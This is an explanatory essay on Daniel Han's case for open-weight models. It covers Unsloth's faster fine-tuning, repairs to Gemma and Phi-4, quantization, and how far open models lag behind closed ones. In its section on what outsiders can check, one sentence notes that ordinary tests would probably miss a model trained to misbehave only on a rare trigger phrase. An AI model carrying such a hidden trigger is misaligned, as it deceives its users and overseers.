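# Daniel Han's case for open-weight models and accessible fine-tuning

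## Open weights, fine-tuning and the aim of Unsloth, 2023 to 2024

Daniel Han is the co-founder and chief executive of Unsloth, a company that makes free software for adapting, compressing and running AI models on people's own computers. He argues that the benefits of AI spread further when anyone can download a model and change it cheaply. He has made this case since late 2023, mostly in talks, interviews and product announcements.

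Han worked at NVIDIA in Sydney from December 2018 to February 2020, speeding up machine-learning algorithms on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI training, according to *Daniel Han*, a profile by the conference organiser AI Engineer. He and his brother Michael launched Unsloth in December 2023. The idea came from a contest that autumn at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, in which entrants had one day and one GPU to train the most accurate language model they could. The brothers reasoned that faster training would lead to a better score.

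### Weights, and who holds them

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program for multiplying them together, so anyone who has both has the model. Training sets the weights. The model predicts the next word of a text, an algorithm slightly adjusts each weight in the direction that would have improved the prediction, and the process repeats an enormous number of times.

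Users of a closed model send their text to a service that the developer or a partner runs, and they never get the weights. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. Strictly speaking, an open-source model also comes with enough code and information about its training data for others to study and rebuild it. Few well-known models meet that standard, and Han, like much of the field, often says "open source" when he means open-weight.

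A downloadable model's licence can still restrict how it is used. The developer Simon Willison points to Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Under its licence, a business that sells access to hosted models and has revenue above $20 million over twelve months needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use. Willison credits Moonshot with not calling this open source.

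Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new data to change its behaviour or skills. It needs far less data and computing time than the original training. But in 2023, most people with an ordinary computer still could not do it, mainly because it required too much memory.

### Why fine-tuning needed so much memory

Take a model with 8 billion weights. At the usual 16 bits (2 bytes) per weight, the file is 16 GB, and a GPU needs that much memory just to hold it. Training needs a lot more. With Adam, the standard optimizer (the algorithm that decides how far to move each weight), a common setup keeps five things in memory for every weight:

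- the weight itself, 2 bytes
- its gradient, meaning the direction and size of the suggested nudge, 2 bytes
- a more precise copy of the weight, so that tiny nudges don't vanish in rounding, 4 bytes
- two running averages of past gradients, 4 bytes each

That is 16 bytes per weight, or 128 GB for the whole model, before counting the intermediate results for the text being processed. NVIDIA's H100, a data-centre card that Han called "extremely pricey" in early 2024, commonly has 80 GB of memory, while a gaming card might have 8 GB.

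Two research papers, neither of them Han's, introduced the methods that largely closed that gap. Edward Hu and colleagues introduced LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, in 2021. They hypothesized that fine-tuning changes each of a model's large matrices, or tables of numbers, in a way simple enough to express with two thin matrices. Suppose one of the model's matrices is 4,096 by 4,096, which makes 16.8 million weights. LoRA freezes all of them and creates two new matrices, one 4,096 by 16 and the other 16 by 4,096. Their product has the same shape as the original matrix and is added to it. Training changes only the 131,072 numbers in the two thin matrices, 0.8% as many as in the original. The 16 is called the "rank", and the user picks it.

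Training adapters saves memory because the frozen weights need no stored gradients, higher-precision copies or running averages. In Meta's Llama 3 8B, rank-16 adapters on all the large matrices in its 32 layers contain about 42 million numbers, which take up roughly 0.7 GB at 16 bytes each.

In 2023, Tim Dettmers and colleagues reduced the memory needed for the remaining 16 GB of frozen weights with QLoRA, which stores each weight in about 4 bits and converts the weights back to higher precision piece by piece as needed for the calculation. Eight billion weights at half a byte each take up 4 GB. Including the adapter and intermediate results, the job that took 128 GB now fits, tightly, on a gaming card.

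Whether fine-tuning with less memory produces a worse model depends on the task, but the early results were decent. In *Efficient finetuning of Llama 3 with FSDP QDoRA* (2024), the research company Answer.AI fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 on maths problems and got the best results from a close relative of QLoRA, which used much less memory than full fine-tuning. The runs were preliminary and nobody had tuned the settings, so they show little more than that such a method can match full fine-tuning on one task.

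### What Unsloth added

Unsloth took LoRA and QLoRA as given and made them run faster in less memory. Han (2023), in *Introducing Unsloth*, describes the method. PyTorch, the standard software for training models, works out gradients automatically, one operation at a time. Han derived them by hand for whole blocks of the model and then looked for cheaper ways to calculate the same thing. In the attention step, where a model relates the words of a text to one another, LoRA adds a pair of thin matrices in three places, so there were six gradients to derive. (He tried ChatGPT for the calculus, found it "quite bad", and went back to paper.)

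Some of the savings come from the order of multiplication. For a text of 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the adapter from the example above, multiplying the text's numbers by the first thin matrix and then the result by the second takes about 131 million multiplications. Combining the two thin matrices first and applying the product to the text gives the same answer but takes about 17 billion. Similar choices arise throughout the chain of calculations. Han also saved memory by overwriting results in place where he could, and he rewrote the kernels, the small programs that run on the GPU, in OpenAI's Triton language.

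None of this involves approximation, so Unsloth could advertise no loss of accuracy compared with ordinary LoRA training. The launch post's headline was training "30x faster", but the same post lists the free version as twice as fast, with half the memory use. On one Tesla T4, an older data-centre card, a run on a popular instruction dataset took 23 hours and 15 minutes with Hugging Face's software and 2 hours and 34 minutes with Unsloth Max, a paid product. Han's announcement on OpenAI's developer forum, *80% faster, 50% less memory, 0% loss of accuracy LLM finetuning*, gives a fivefold speed gain for free local use, so the gain presumably depends a lot on the card and the data. All of these are Han's own benchmarks. The table in Unsloth's project description for its November 2026 release lists speed gains of 1.5 to 2 times for the free notebooks, with memory savings between 20% and 80%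 depending on the model.

### The early-2024 interview

Han gave his fullest early statement of Unsloth's aim in *Efficient LLM training with Unsloth.ai Co-Founder*, an undated episode of the podcast (un)supervised learning pod, from early 2024 judging by its contents. He told the host, "The goal is to democratize AI for everyone", and added that for now this meant only fine-tuning.

Han said that people with 8 GB graphics cards could not train a language model before, but that with Unsloth it "just fits". He said users were retraining Mistral and Llama, which he called English-based, in Vietnamese, Portuguese, Spanish and Mandarin. His "ultimate mission", which he made clear was a plan for later, was a program on everyone's home computer that would read all of its owner's personal data, upload none of it, and fine-tune a model on it every day until the owner had a personal ChatGPT.

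"Democratize" is carrying several promises at once here, and the evidence for them is uneven.

Lower cost has the best support, both from the arithmetic above and from the launch post, which reports peak memory of 7.5 GB for one fine-tuning run on a T4, just under Han's 8 GB. But Unsloth lowers only the cost of adapting a model. Meta and Mistral had already paid for the original training, which Unsloth does not enable a home user to repeat. Han also hoped to reduce energy use. Halving the time of a run should help, unless cheaper runs lead people to do many more of them.

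Privacy depends on whose computer trains or runs the model, not on whether the weights are open. Unsloth's easiest route in 2024 was a free notebook on Google Colab, which requires users to send their data to Google's machines for training. Someone without a suitable graphics card would have struggled to get training that was both free and private. Anyone who rents an open-weight model from a hosting company also has to send their data to another company's machines.

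Control is the promised benefit that follows most directly from having the weights, because nobody can remove a file from a user's disk, quietly alter it or raise its price. Users are still bound by licence terms like Kimi K3's, and they depend on the companies that train open models to release better ones.

Han based the language claim on what users told him and cited no test scores. The claim seems plausible for Spanish or Mandarin, since a model trained on the web has already learned from a good deal of text in both, and fine-tuning mostly has to make use of what it learned. For a language with little written text, the problem is a shortage of training data, which cheaper training doesn't fix.

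The personal model is the most ambitious of Han's examples and the furthest from what Unsloth later released. Daily fine-tuning may not be the best way to build it. In the same interview, Han explained retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model searches a library of documents for an answer instead of learning their contents. Unsloth's later desktop program does this with a local folder and updates the index as files change. Users can also fine-tune a model with the program, but Unsloth does not list automatic daily training on personal files as a feature.

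### From fine-tuning to "local AI"

For most of 2024, Unsloth's stated aim remained focused on fine-tuning. In VentureBeat's *GitHub Accelerator fuels open source AI revolution empowering startups to democratize access* (2024), Han said he and his brother wanted to make fine-tuning "extremely easy for people". In a newsletter in the second half of that year, Unsloth promised Unsloth Studio, a visual interface for people who would rather not write code, which would also work entirely offline.

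Studio came out in March 2026, well behind that schedule. By then the aim had widened, and Unsloth introduced it as a no-code tool for running models as well as training them. In a May post, the brothers wrote that they had always wanted to "help democratize AI", and that the way to do it was to make open models more accurate, faster and easier to use (Unsloth, 2026). This is broadly consistent with the 2024 podcast, although the aim stated there was limited to fine-tuning. In a shorter notice about the same news, Unsloth described its mission as making "local AI accessible to everyone".

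Unsloth Desktop followed in August 2026, for Windows, macOS and Linux. According to Unsloth's announcement, it offers training, image and video generation, web search, and links to coding agents such as Claude Code. In his review *Everything on One Machine*, the educator Michael Wagner (2026) recommends it as AI that works "without a single byte leaving your computer". That is true of a chat with a downloaded model, but it can't be true when the user searches the web or connects Desktop to OpenAI's or Anthropic's cloud models.

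### Investors, licences and users

Han has a commercial interest in demand for open models. Unsloth began without outside investors. In May 2024 GitHub (2024) gave it $40,000, access to up to $350,000 in credits, and other benefits, without taking a stake. Unsloth then joined the summer 2024 batch of the start-up accelerator Y Combinator. The venture capital firm Lightspeed lists it among its companies, though Lightspeed's *Unsloth* gives no amount. Zero G Talent's job-board listing, *Unsloth AI*, puts the total raised at $540,000 as of September 2024 and reproduces a hiring pitch that names Logan Kilpatrick of Google and Canva's co-founder Cliff Obrecht as backers. That total equals GitHub's grant plus Y Combinator's standard $500,000, so it probably leaves out other money. NVIDIA, which sells the cards that most local AI runs on, worked with Unsloth on the Desktop release.

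Unsloth has made free several features it once charged for. At launch, using several GPUs required the paid Pro version, and AMD and Intel cards required Max. In April 2025, according to its pricing page, Unsloth still limited the free version to a single GPU and to LoRA training, and reserved full training for enterprise customers. Those limits mattered little to someone at home with one card but a lot to a university lab with four. Unsloth had also announced plans in its 2024 newsletter for a hosted platform with "exclusive" 30-times-faster training, which fits awkwardly with the aim of democratization. By November 2026 the free package included multi-GPU use, full fine-tuning, and AMD and Intel support, and Unsloth's project description mentioned no paid tier.

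The remaining restriction is in the licences. The core package is under Apache 2.0, which lets anyone build it into a closed product. The Studio interface is under AGPL-3.0, which requires a company that modifies the code and offers it to users over a network to give those users its modified source. This makes it harder for a larger company to turn Studio into a closed hosted service. In *Unsloth Studio*, the Hacker News discussion of the March 2026 launch, a user asked what Unsloth's income was, since it gave so much away with no clear product behind it. Han answered a bug report in the thread. The closest the project description comes to answering the user's question is a statement that the two-licence structure "helps support ongoing Unsloth development".

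Many people use Unsloth. Its code had about 3,000 stars on GitHub (a star is roughly a bookmark) at the time of the podcast, 38,080 in May 2025 according to the project index Ecosyste.ms, and about 75,000 in August 2026 according to AI Engineer. In a May 2026 post, the brothers reported more than 250 million model downloads and over 200 contributors to the code. Downloads are a poor measure of how many people use the models, because one person or automated system can fetch the same file many times. They are an even worse measure of fine-tuning, because the files are mostly compressed versions of other companies' models, and the brothers note that all of them can be run but only some can be trained. Han had already noticed in early 2024 that some users opened his training notebook only to convert a model into a format their own computer could run.

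## Repairing and compressing published models, 2024 to 2026

Han's strongest practical argument for open weights comes from Unsloth's work on other companies' models. Anyone with a model's weights can look for mistakes in the software that runs them and make a smaller copy that fits on a cheaper machine. Users of a closed model have to wait for its developer to do either.

### Gemma's lost positions

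Google released Gemma, a family of small open-weight models, in February 2024. Several programs could run it, including one from Google DeepMind, one for Google's Keras library and one from Hugging Face, the company that hosts most open models. These programs produced different numbers from the same weights and text, although their results should have matched.

In a workshop that summer, Han explained that he looked for the causes by comparing the programs' code and their activations, the numbers that each layer of the model passes to the next (Han (2024), *Low Level Technicals of LLMs*). If two versions of a layer turn the same input into different outputs, at least one of them is wrong, which narrows the search to a few lines of code.

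One of the bugs affected how Gemma tracked word order. Gemma gives each token a position number and rotates the token's values by an angle that depends on that number. Hugging Face's code stored the position numbers in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that can represent every whole number up to 256 but only every 32nd one between 4,096 and 8,192. Unsloth reported within days of the release that positions 8,189, 8,190 and 8,191 had all become 8,192. By the same arithmetic, the last 16 tokens in Gemma's full window of 8,192 tokens shared a single position.

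Keras had the same fault, but DeepMind's version kept positions as 32-bit whole numbers. Hugging Face included the brothers' correction in its next update. A later paper, *When Precision Meets Position* (2025), independently found that bfloat16 disturbs this kind of position encoding and that the damage grows as texts get longer.

By 6 March the list had eight entries, set out in *Fixing All Gemma Bugs* (Daniel and Michael Han, 2024). For some of them, the correct calculation is the one Gemma was trained with, even though a more precise one exists. Gemma's own code rounds the square root of 3,072 from 55.4256 to 55.5 before multiplying certain values by it, so a program that uses the more precise number departs from what the model learned with. Similarly, some versions used the exact form of a function called GELU instead of the approximation Gemma uses. Han (2024) opened another talk, *Fixing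 bugs in Gemma, Llama & Phi-3*, with the GELU example.

It is less clear how much the fixes improved Gemma's answers. At the workshop, someone who had fine-tuned a small Gemma model before the fixes said it scored better on a leaderboard afterwards, with no retraining. Han declined to name a cause because several fixes had gone in together. Unsloth says it has worked directly with Google's team on fixes to the first three generations of Gemma.

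The episode is good evidence that outsiders can repair a published model. It is weaker evidence that published models end up working better than closed ones, because several of the bugs arose only when other people rewrote Google's code, and a closed model's developer has fewer versions to keep consistent.

Microsoft's Phi-4 is a clearer case because the faults were in the developer's own release. Willison had noticed stray end-of-message markers in the model's answers. In *Phi-4 Bug Fixes by Unsloth*, Willison (2025) credited the Han brothers with tracing the markers to a bug in the file that sets how text is split into tokens. The template that formats conversations also had a smaller bug.

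In the talk *Special topics in Kernels, RL, Reward Hacking in Agents*, Han (2026) also listed repairs to OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss and to models from Meta and DeepSeek. He said Unsloth now helps laboratories fix some problems before release. Other problems appear only once many people use a model, and he complained that large companies typically wait a week for someone else to find them. He asked who would fix the bugs if everyone waited. But a company that waits gets a better model with less trouble, so his advice not to wait helps users as a group more than it helps the company that follows it.

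### An averaging error in training software

The repair Han most readily cites as an improvement for everyone was a fix to training software in October 2024. Training usually processes a batch of texts at a time. When a batch is too big for the GPU's memory, the software splits it, computes the gradients for each piece, and adds them together before updating the weights. This method, called gradient accumulation, should give the same result as processing the whole batch at once.

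The software incorrectly averaged the loss, which is the measure of error that training tries to reduce. Suppose a batch has two texts, one of 10 tokens with an average loss of 2.0 and one of 90 tokens with an average loss of 1.0. The total loss is 20 plus 90, and dividing by 100 tokens gives 1.1. The software instead averaged 2.0 and 1.0 to get 1.5, so each token in the short text counted nine times as much as each token in the long one.

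In *Bugs in LLM Training*, Daniel and Michael Han (2024) describe tracing this problem by training with a total batch of 16 texts, split in different ways. The loss rose with the number of pieces. When the brothers removed the division by text length, all the loss curves lined up, which pointed to the division rather than the rounding many people had blamed. They also compared the trained LoRA adapters. Splitting the batch into more pieces moved the adapter's weights further from those of a full-batch run, and the corrected method reduced that distance more than tenfold.

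The brothers credit the discovery of the error to a researcher they name as Zhaofeng, who found it in 2021, and to Benjamin Marie, who found it again the week before their post. They worked out the cause and got a fix into wide use. Hugging Face worked with them on a correction to its own training software within two days, and its *Transformers documentation* still points readers to an explanation of the fix. Unsloth's fix didn't cover every model Unsloth supported until its *March Release* (2025).

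In the 2026 talk, Han said the fix "increased accuracy by one to three percent" across the whole training stack. The original post doesn't provide enough support for this claim, because it reports losses and distances between weights but no test scores. The benefit also depends on how much the texts vary in length. The brothers' own algebra shows that the faulty method gives the right answer when all the texts are the same length, so a run that packs its data into equal blocks gains almost nothing. The error doesn't always raise the loss, either. The brothers' proof that it does assumes that every text has the same total loss. If the two averages in the example above are swapped, the correct figure is 1.9, but the faulty method still gives 1.5.

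This repair also depended less on open weights than the Gemma fixes did, because the mistake was in openly published training code and could have affected anyone training a model from scratch. Open weights helped mainly by giving many more people a reason to use that code.

### Compressing some layers more than others

Outsiders can also quantize a published model, which means storing its weights in fewer bits. In one simple 4-bit format, the software takes 32 weights at a time, chooses a scale for the group, and replaces each weight with a whole number from −8 to 7. Multiplying that number by the scale gives back roughly the original weight. A few unusually large weights can do a lot of damage, because each one forces a larger scale on its whole group. If the largest weight in a group is 0.7, a scale of 0.1 works well, and a weight of 0.33 comes back as 0.3. If one weight in the group is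 7, the scale has to be 1, and 0.33 comes back as 0.

Unsloth's answer is dynamic quantization, which uses more bits where they matter. Han described the procedure in the 2026 talk:

1. Run a representative sample of text through the model and record what comes out of each layer.
2. Find the layers that barely change what passes through them, which Han likened to filler, and compress those to as little as 1 bit per weight.
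3. Keep the layers that change it a lot at higher precision, often 8 or 16 bits. Parts that handle images or sound belong here too.

The model needs no training afterwards. An audience member asked about deleting the filler layers instead. Han said this works, but that the remaining layers then need retraining to make up for the loss.

His favourite example is Qwen2-VL-2B, a small vision model that takes up 4.11 GB at 16 bits. In *Dynamic 4-bit Quantization*, Daniel and Michael Han (2024) tested it on a picture of a train. Cutting every layer to 4 bits shrank the file to 1.36 GB, but the model then described a colourful coastal scene. When they left some of the sensitive parts unquantized, the file was 1.81 GB and the model identified the train again. This test covers only one picture and one model, and another result in the same post is less clear-cut. Pixtral, a larger vision model, gave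 a better reading of a dental X-ray after dynamic quantization than after ordinary quantization, but it matched the original only with about 3.5 GB more.

Compression matters most for the largest open models. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, takes up 1.5 TB at full size. Han said Unsloth's 1-bit version was 86% smaller and only 14% "less dumb", presumably meaning 14% dumber, but 14% is the share of the file size that remains. Unsloth's *GLM-5.2 GGUF Benchmarks!* reports a larger loss. The 1-bit version's top prediction for the next token matches the original's 76.2% of the time, so it differs about 24% of the time. The 2-bit version is 84% smaller and matches about 82% of the time.

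An 86% cut still leaves about 210 GB, while an ordinary home computer has perhaps 8 to 32 GB of memory. Unsloth ran the model on a Mac Studio with 256 GB, at about 21.6 tokens per second, and in a post on Hugging Face compared its answer to one prompt with those of two closed models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. A user replied that a comparison with other models of the same size would make more sense. This is a good objection, because someone with 256 GB of memory could instead run a smaller model with less compression. The biggest models also keep growing. The largest Qwen3.8 is 4.9 TB and still needs 397 GB at 1 bit, according to Unsloth.

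### How much of the model survives

Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller model in the same family, does fit on ordinary machines, since Unsloth's most compressed versions take up about 8 GB or less. Unsloth reports that a heavily compressed version scores 77% on the same next-token measure used for GLM-5.2, a figure that is easy to misread as 77% of the original's ability. Each token a model writes affects the ones after it, so small differences add up. Unsloth therefore ran a harder test, in which the original and the compressed model each continued 300 unfamiliar prompts for 32 tokens, and agreement fell to about 8%.

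A compressed model can answer differently from the original and still answer well. But the 1-bit versions of Qwen3.8-27B did get worse in practice. Unsloth warns that they loop, return empty replies and fail to call tools, and recommends them only for short factual questions. A 9.83 GB version, two gigabytes larger, did much better. It scored about 25% on the 32-token test and wrote a working web program with one small bug.

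1-bit compression does less damage to bigger models. In its November 2026 update, Unsloth reports that 1-bit versions of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next scored 69.5% and 68.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests models on command-line tasks. The warning against using 1-bit models as agents shouldn't be applied to these two.

Nearly all of these results come from Unsloth's tests of its own files, but two comparisons had some outside input. Benjamin Marie, one of the people who found the gradient accumulation error, tested compressed models on coding and general knowledge, and Unsloth's versions beat others that were about 8 GB larger. However, Unsloth chose to display those results. The brothers also submitted their repaired Phi-4 to a leaderboard run by Hugging Face. By their account, the 4-bit version scored well above Microsoft's official 16-bit one, but this comparison doesn't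 separate the effect of the repairs from that of the compression.

### What outsiders can check

The repairs can be used to argue that people can trust open models because anyone can check them, but this is much truer of code than of weights. A programmer can read the line that converts position numbers to bfloat16 and see that it's wrong, but nobody can find a bad weight by reading through 27 billion of them. Outsiders can study parts of an open model's internals, which users of a closed model can't, but mostly they have to run the model and see what it does. Ordinary tests would probably miss it if someone had trained the model to misbehave only in response to a rare phrase.

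Even the tests are easy to implement incorrectly. Unsloth found that Llama 3.1 8B should score about 68.2% on MMLU, a standard multiple-choice exam, and that a faulty implementation can lower the score to 35%. There are also questions that only the developer can settle. Han noticed in 2024 that different versions of Mistral's models split the same text into different tokens, and told his workshop that he didn't know which was right (Han, 2024). Hugging Face's staff told him that some versions were correct and that Mistral had forgotten to update others.

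Permission to check also doesn't mean that anyone will. The gradient accumulation error stayed in widely used public code for about three years after it was first discovered. Anyone who downloads a compressed model is trusting whoever compressed it as well as the original developer. They could compare it with the original, but for GLM-5.2 that would mean running a 1.5 TB model.

Openness lets an outsider prove a fault and supply the fix, as happened with Gemma and Phi-4. That is a good reason to trust the software around a model more over time, but it gives much less assurance about how the model will behave.

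### Software against hardware

Han also concludes from this work that software now matters more than hardware. In the 2026 talk he said that moving from 32-bit to 4-bit numbers had made GPUs 32 times faster, while smaller transistors had made them only three times faster. He explained that a number in these formats has an exponent, which sets its size, and a mantissa, which holds its digits. The circuitry for multiplying grows roughly with the bits in the exponent plus the square of the bits in the mantissa. That sum is 8 + 23², or 537, for a 32-bit number and 2 + 1², or 3, for a 4-bit number, which leaves little room to go lower.

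Han expects further progress to come from algorithms. One of his examples is gradient checkpointing, which recalculates some intermediate results during training instead of storing them. He said it reduces memory use by about 70% and makes training 10% to 15% slower. He also doubts that companies selling specialised AI chips will last on their own, because laboratories keep changing how their models work.

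Han counts number formats as software, which is questionable because a 4-bit format speeds up calculation only if the chip has circuits built for it. He conceded that tensor cores, the units that do this work, are "not really a software trick". If the gains from number formats are counted as hardware gains instead, hardware contributes more than software by his own figures.

His claim holds up better for people who can't buy the newest chips, since better software is the only improvement they get for free. Even they may not need much handwritten GPU code. Unsloth started with such code, but Han now advises programmers to try PyTorch's automatic compiler first because it performs better in his benchmarks. For the largest models, software alone isn't enough. Compression reduced GLM-5.2 to 210 GB, but running it at home still took a computer with 256 GB of memory.

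## Han on closed laboratories and the gap with open models, 2024 to 2026

Fixing and shrinking open models does people little good if those models are far behind the closed ones. Han discussed whether they are in the 2026 talk, at the AI Engineer World's Fair in San Francisco. He almost certainly gave it on Monday 29 June, because AI Engineer (2026) set that day aside for workshops and Han mentioned a model preview that had come out "just on Friday".

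### The "open source drought"

Han says the closed laboratories' models improved little for about a year, from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, and he thinks nobody knew what to try next. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, which reasons at length before it answers. Han illustrated the change with a chart from the evaluator METR, which tracks the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take humans. By his reading, that length used to double every seven months and now doubles every three and a half.

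Developers of open models didn't know how to reproduce o1-preview. Han said they were stuck for "six months to eight months", a period he called the "open source drought", until the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and showed how to train a model to reason.

The method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a question, a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Nobody has to write out the reasoning. In DeepSeek's version, called GRPO, the model tries the same question several times, and training compares each score with the group's average. If two of eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25. The right attempts are 0.75 above it and the wrong ones 0.25 below, so training pushes the model strongly towards the right attempts and weakly away from the wrong ones. GRPO also doesn't need the second model that earlier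 methods used to estimate the expected score, a point Han stressed in a 2025 workshop.

The drought was probably shorter than Han remembers. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts R1 130 days behind the closed models when it came out. Han may have been counting the time other developers needed to learn from it. R1 was also less useful than its scores suggested. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues wrote in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (August 2026) that nobody had used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas the newer GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding jobs that people pay Anthropic for.

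### How to measure a lag

After the release of GLM-5.2, Han estimated that open models were about four months behind closed ones. One can calculate such a lag by finding the best open model's score on a benchmark on a given date, then counting back to the day a closed model first scored that well.

The lag between open and closed models grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, so measuring it only on release days gives a smaller number than averaging it over the whole year. On 3 December 2026, for example, the leading open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337 on an index that Raschka used. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, and neither model had changed since then.

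A lag also measures only how long open models took to match older closed models. In June, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, which fits Han's figure. But GLM-5.2 scored 51 when the best closed model already scored 60, and nobody could know then how long open developers would need to reach 60.

The estimated lag also depends on what counts as a match. The research group Epoch AI averaged the daily lag from January to late May 2026 and got four months when it treated an open model as level with a closed one unless the closed one was better by a statistically significant margin. The average rose to six months when the open model had to have the higher score. Epoch AI thinks its estimate may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and closed laboratories sometimes hold back their best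 models. The first effect looks large. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated comparison across 17 benchmarks, gives a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones.

### The December projection

Han then showed a trend line and said open models would "one hundred percent catch up" by December if the trend continued. He added "who knows" and didn't defend the projection further.

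It was probably a version of a chart that Dborin (2026) challenged in *Prediction* the same month. On one popular index, open models' lag behind closed ones had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and a straight-line projection reached zero around 3 December 2026. Dborin repeated the analysis on 18 benchmarks and found that the average lag was flat, at just under five months. The lag in coding had fallen from 15 months to one or two, but on most other tests it had grown somewhat.

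A straight line is also an odd choice for modeling the gap. If it reaches zero in December, it falls below zero in January, which would mean open models had taken the lead. Developers who catch up by learning from the leaders have less left to learn as they get closer, so there is no reason to expect them to overtake the leaders at the same speed.

On 3 December, the day the trend line was supposed to reach zero, the best open model was 93 days behind closed models by Raschka's measure. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka used a different index from the trend line's, but other autumn results also show open models trailing. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, put the gap in September at about 7 months on a test of reasoning about photos of furniture assembly. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind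 on cyber* reported that lag for GLM-5.3, the top open model on Epoch AI's index of hacking and security skills.

Han has a better case that the gap narrowed in some areas. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports a lag of 4 to 7 months on the institute's own security tests in July, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months on METR's tasks and reports that open models are improving faster, with a doubling time of 3.9 months against 5.5 for closed models. However, Mozilla favours open models, and it also writes that the gap "resets every release cycle".

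That last description fits the evidence best. By Raschka's count, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November 2026. Most releases between them were further behind. A lag that varies between two and six months, depending on the test and on who released last, explains these numbers without any trend towards zero.

Han's argument about spreading the benefits of AI doesn't depend on the gap closing. Someone who was happy with the best closed model in February could get much the same ability from an open one in June, for less money. AISI compared Claude Opus 4.6 with GLM-5.2, an open model released four months later, on security tasks that both solved every time. It calculated a cost of $15.17 per task for Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2.

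But a four-month lag is a bigger handicap than it used to be. When the length of tasks that models could handle doubled every seven months, a model four months ahead could handle tasks about 1.5 times as long. At Han's newer figure of three and a half months, it can handle tasks 2.2 times as long. That difference matters to anyone competing with people who have the best model, such as a security team facing attackers.

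### What closed services don't show

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and software turns the scores into probabilities and picks a token. Anyone with the weights can read all of these scores. Han pointed out that closed laboratories don't hand over the full set and show a model's reasoning only in summary. He said this while explaining how developers copy models, more as a description than a complaint, but these limits also affect ordinary users. Unsloth checks its compressed files by comparing their next-token predictions with the original model's. Outsiders can't fully run that check on a closed service, so they have to rely on test scores if they suspect it has got worse.

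Han's example was a tracker run by MarginLab. Every day it tests Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on a random sample of 50 coding tasks, and it does the same for OpenAI's Codex. Han said the scores tended to dip before a new model came out, sometimes for weeks. He also saw a long decline in the Codex scores.

An audience member said of the same chart, "I see no pattern," and argued that random noise would produce similar peaks and troughs. Han replied that a moving average would show the decline, then retreated to the narrower claim that there were sudden drops worth explaining.

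The objection is strong. If an agent can solve about half the tasks, random variation will leave its daily score within about 14 points of the true figure on 19 days out of 20. A seven-day average, with 350 tasks, reduces that margin to about 5 points. Han recommended such an average but showed the daily scores, without margins of error. Even weekly averages will sometimes stray over many months, and someone looking for a dip before each release will find a few. The long decline is even weaker evidence because the tracker switches to each new model as it comes out, which Han acknowledged when questioned.

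At least one of the drops was real, because Anthropic said so. After an AMD employee complained about Claude Code, Anthropic published an explanation on 23 April 2026. Han's summary was that the model's earlier reasoning disappeared whenever a user asked a second question, and that the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives, was bad. The conference's write-up of Han's talk is more exact and lists three causes:

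- Claude Code had the model reason less than before.
- A feature meant to clear old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour went on clearing it at every later turn.
- A new instruction to be less wordy made the answers worse.

All three faults were in Claude Code, the program around the model (its "harness"). Anthropic said they didn't affect the API, which other companies' software uses to reach the model. This explanation supports none of the several other theories Han had suggested, including crude compression, faulty chips and prompts meant for the next model. He also cited a separate incident from September 2025, which Anthropic traced to differences in how Google's TPU chips and ordinary GPUs picked the next token. That incident resembles the problem with Gemma, where several programs ran the same weights and got different results.

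So Han is right that a closed service can get worse without its users knowing why, and the April case shows that the laboratory itself can take a while to find the cause. Neither explanation is evidence that Anthropic was secretly cutting quality to save money. Open weights alone wouldn't have prevented the April faults, because a developer who runs an open model through someone else's coding agent is exposed to the same kind of mistake unless they also keep a fixed version of the agent.

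### Uneven hosting of open models

Han criticized the open-model side at least as harshly as the closed laboratories. Most people who use a large open model rent it from an inference provider, a company that runs the model on its own machines. Many providers may offer the same model. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to these providers, had tested several and found that the best scored 76.4% running GLM-5.2 and the worst 62.4%. Han said most of them were "throughput maxing, but they are accuracy minimizing", because they compete on speed and price, which customers can see.

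The same question about noise applies here. Han didn't name the test behind the two figures or say how many questions it had. With 200 questions, each score would have a margin of error of about 6 points either way, and a 14-point spread would be hard to attribute to chance. With 50 questions, the margin would be about 13 points, and comparing the best and worst of many providers exaggerates the difference further. Still, providers can damage a model in many ways, from compressing it too much to running it with faulty software.

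Han gave closed laboratories credit for how they deliver their models. They "control the supply chain", so there is one version of Claude to get right, and a fix reaches everyone at once. When an open model disappoints, people blame the model, but Han thinks providers are giving open source a bad name. Mozilla's 2026 developer survey supports the idea that delivery is a bigger problem than ability. Developers got open models into production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. 27% named computing costs as an obstacle and 23% named the difficulty of deployment, while 17% said the models weren't good enough.

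Users of an open model can leave a bad provider for another or, as Han advised, download the weights and run them with llama.cpp, a free program he considers the least buggy option. That is good advice for a small model, but most people can't run GLM-5.2 themselves, and they also lack the time to test a dozen providers. They still depend on companies they can't check, and their main gain over users of a closed model is that they can switch between several.

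### Distillation

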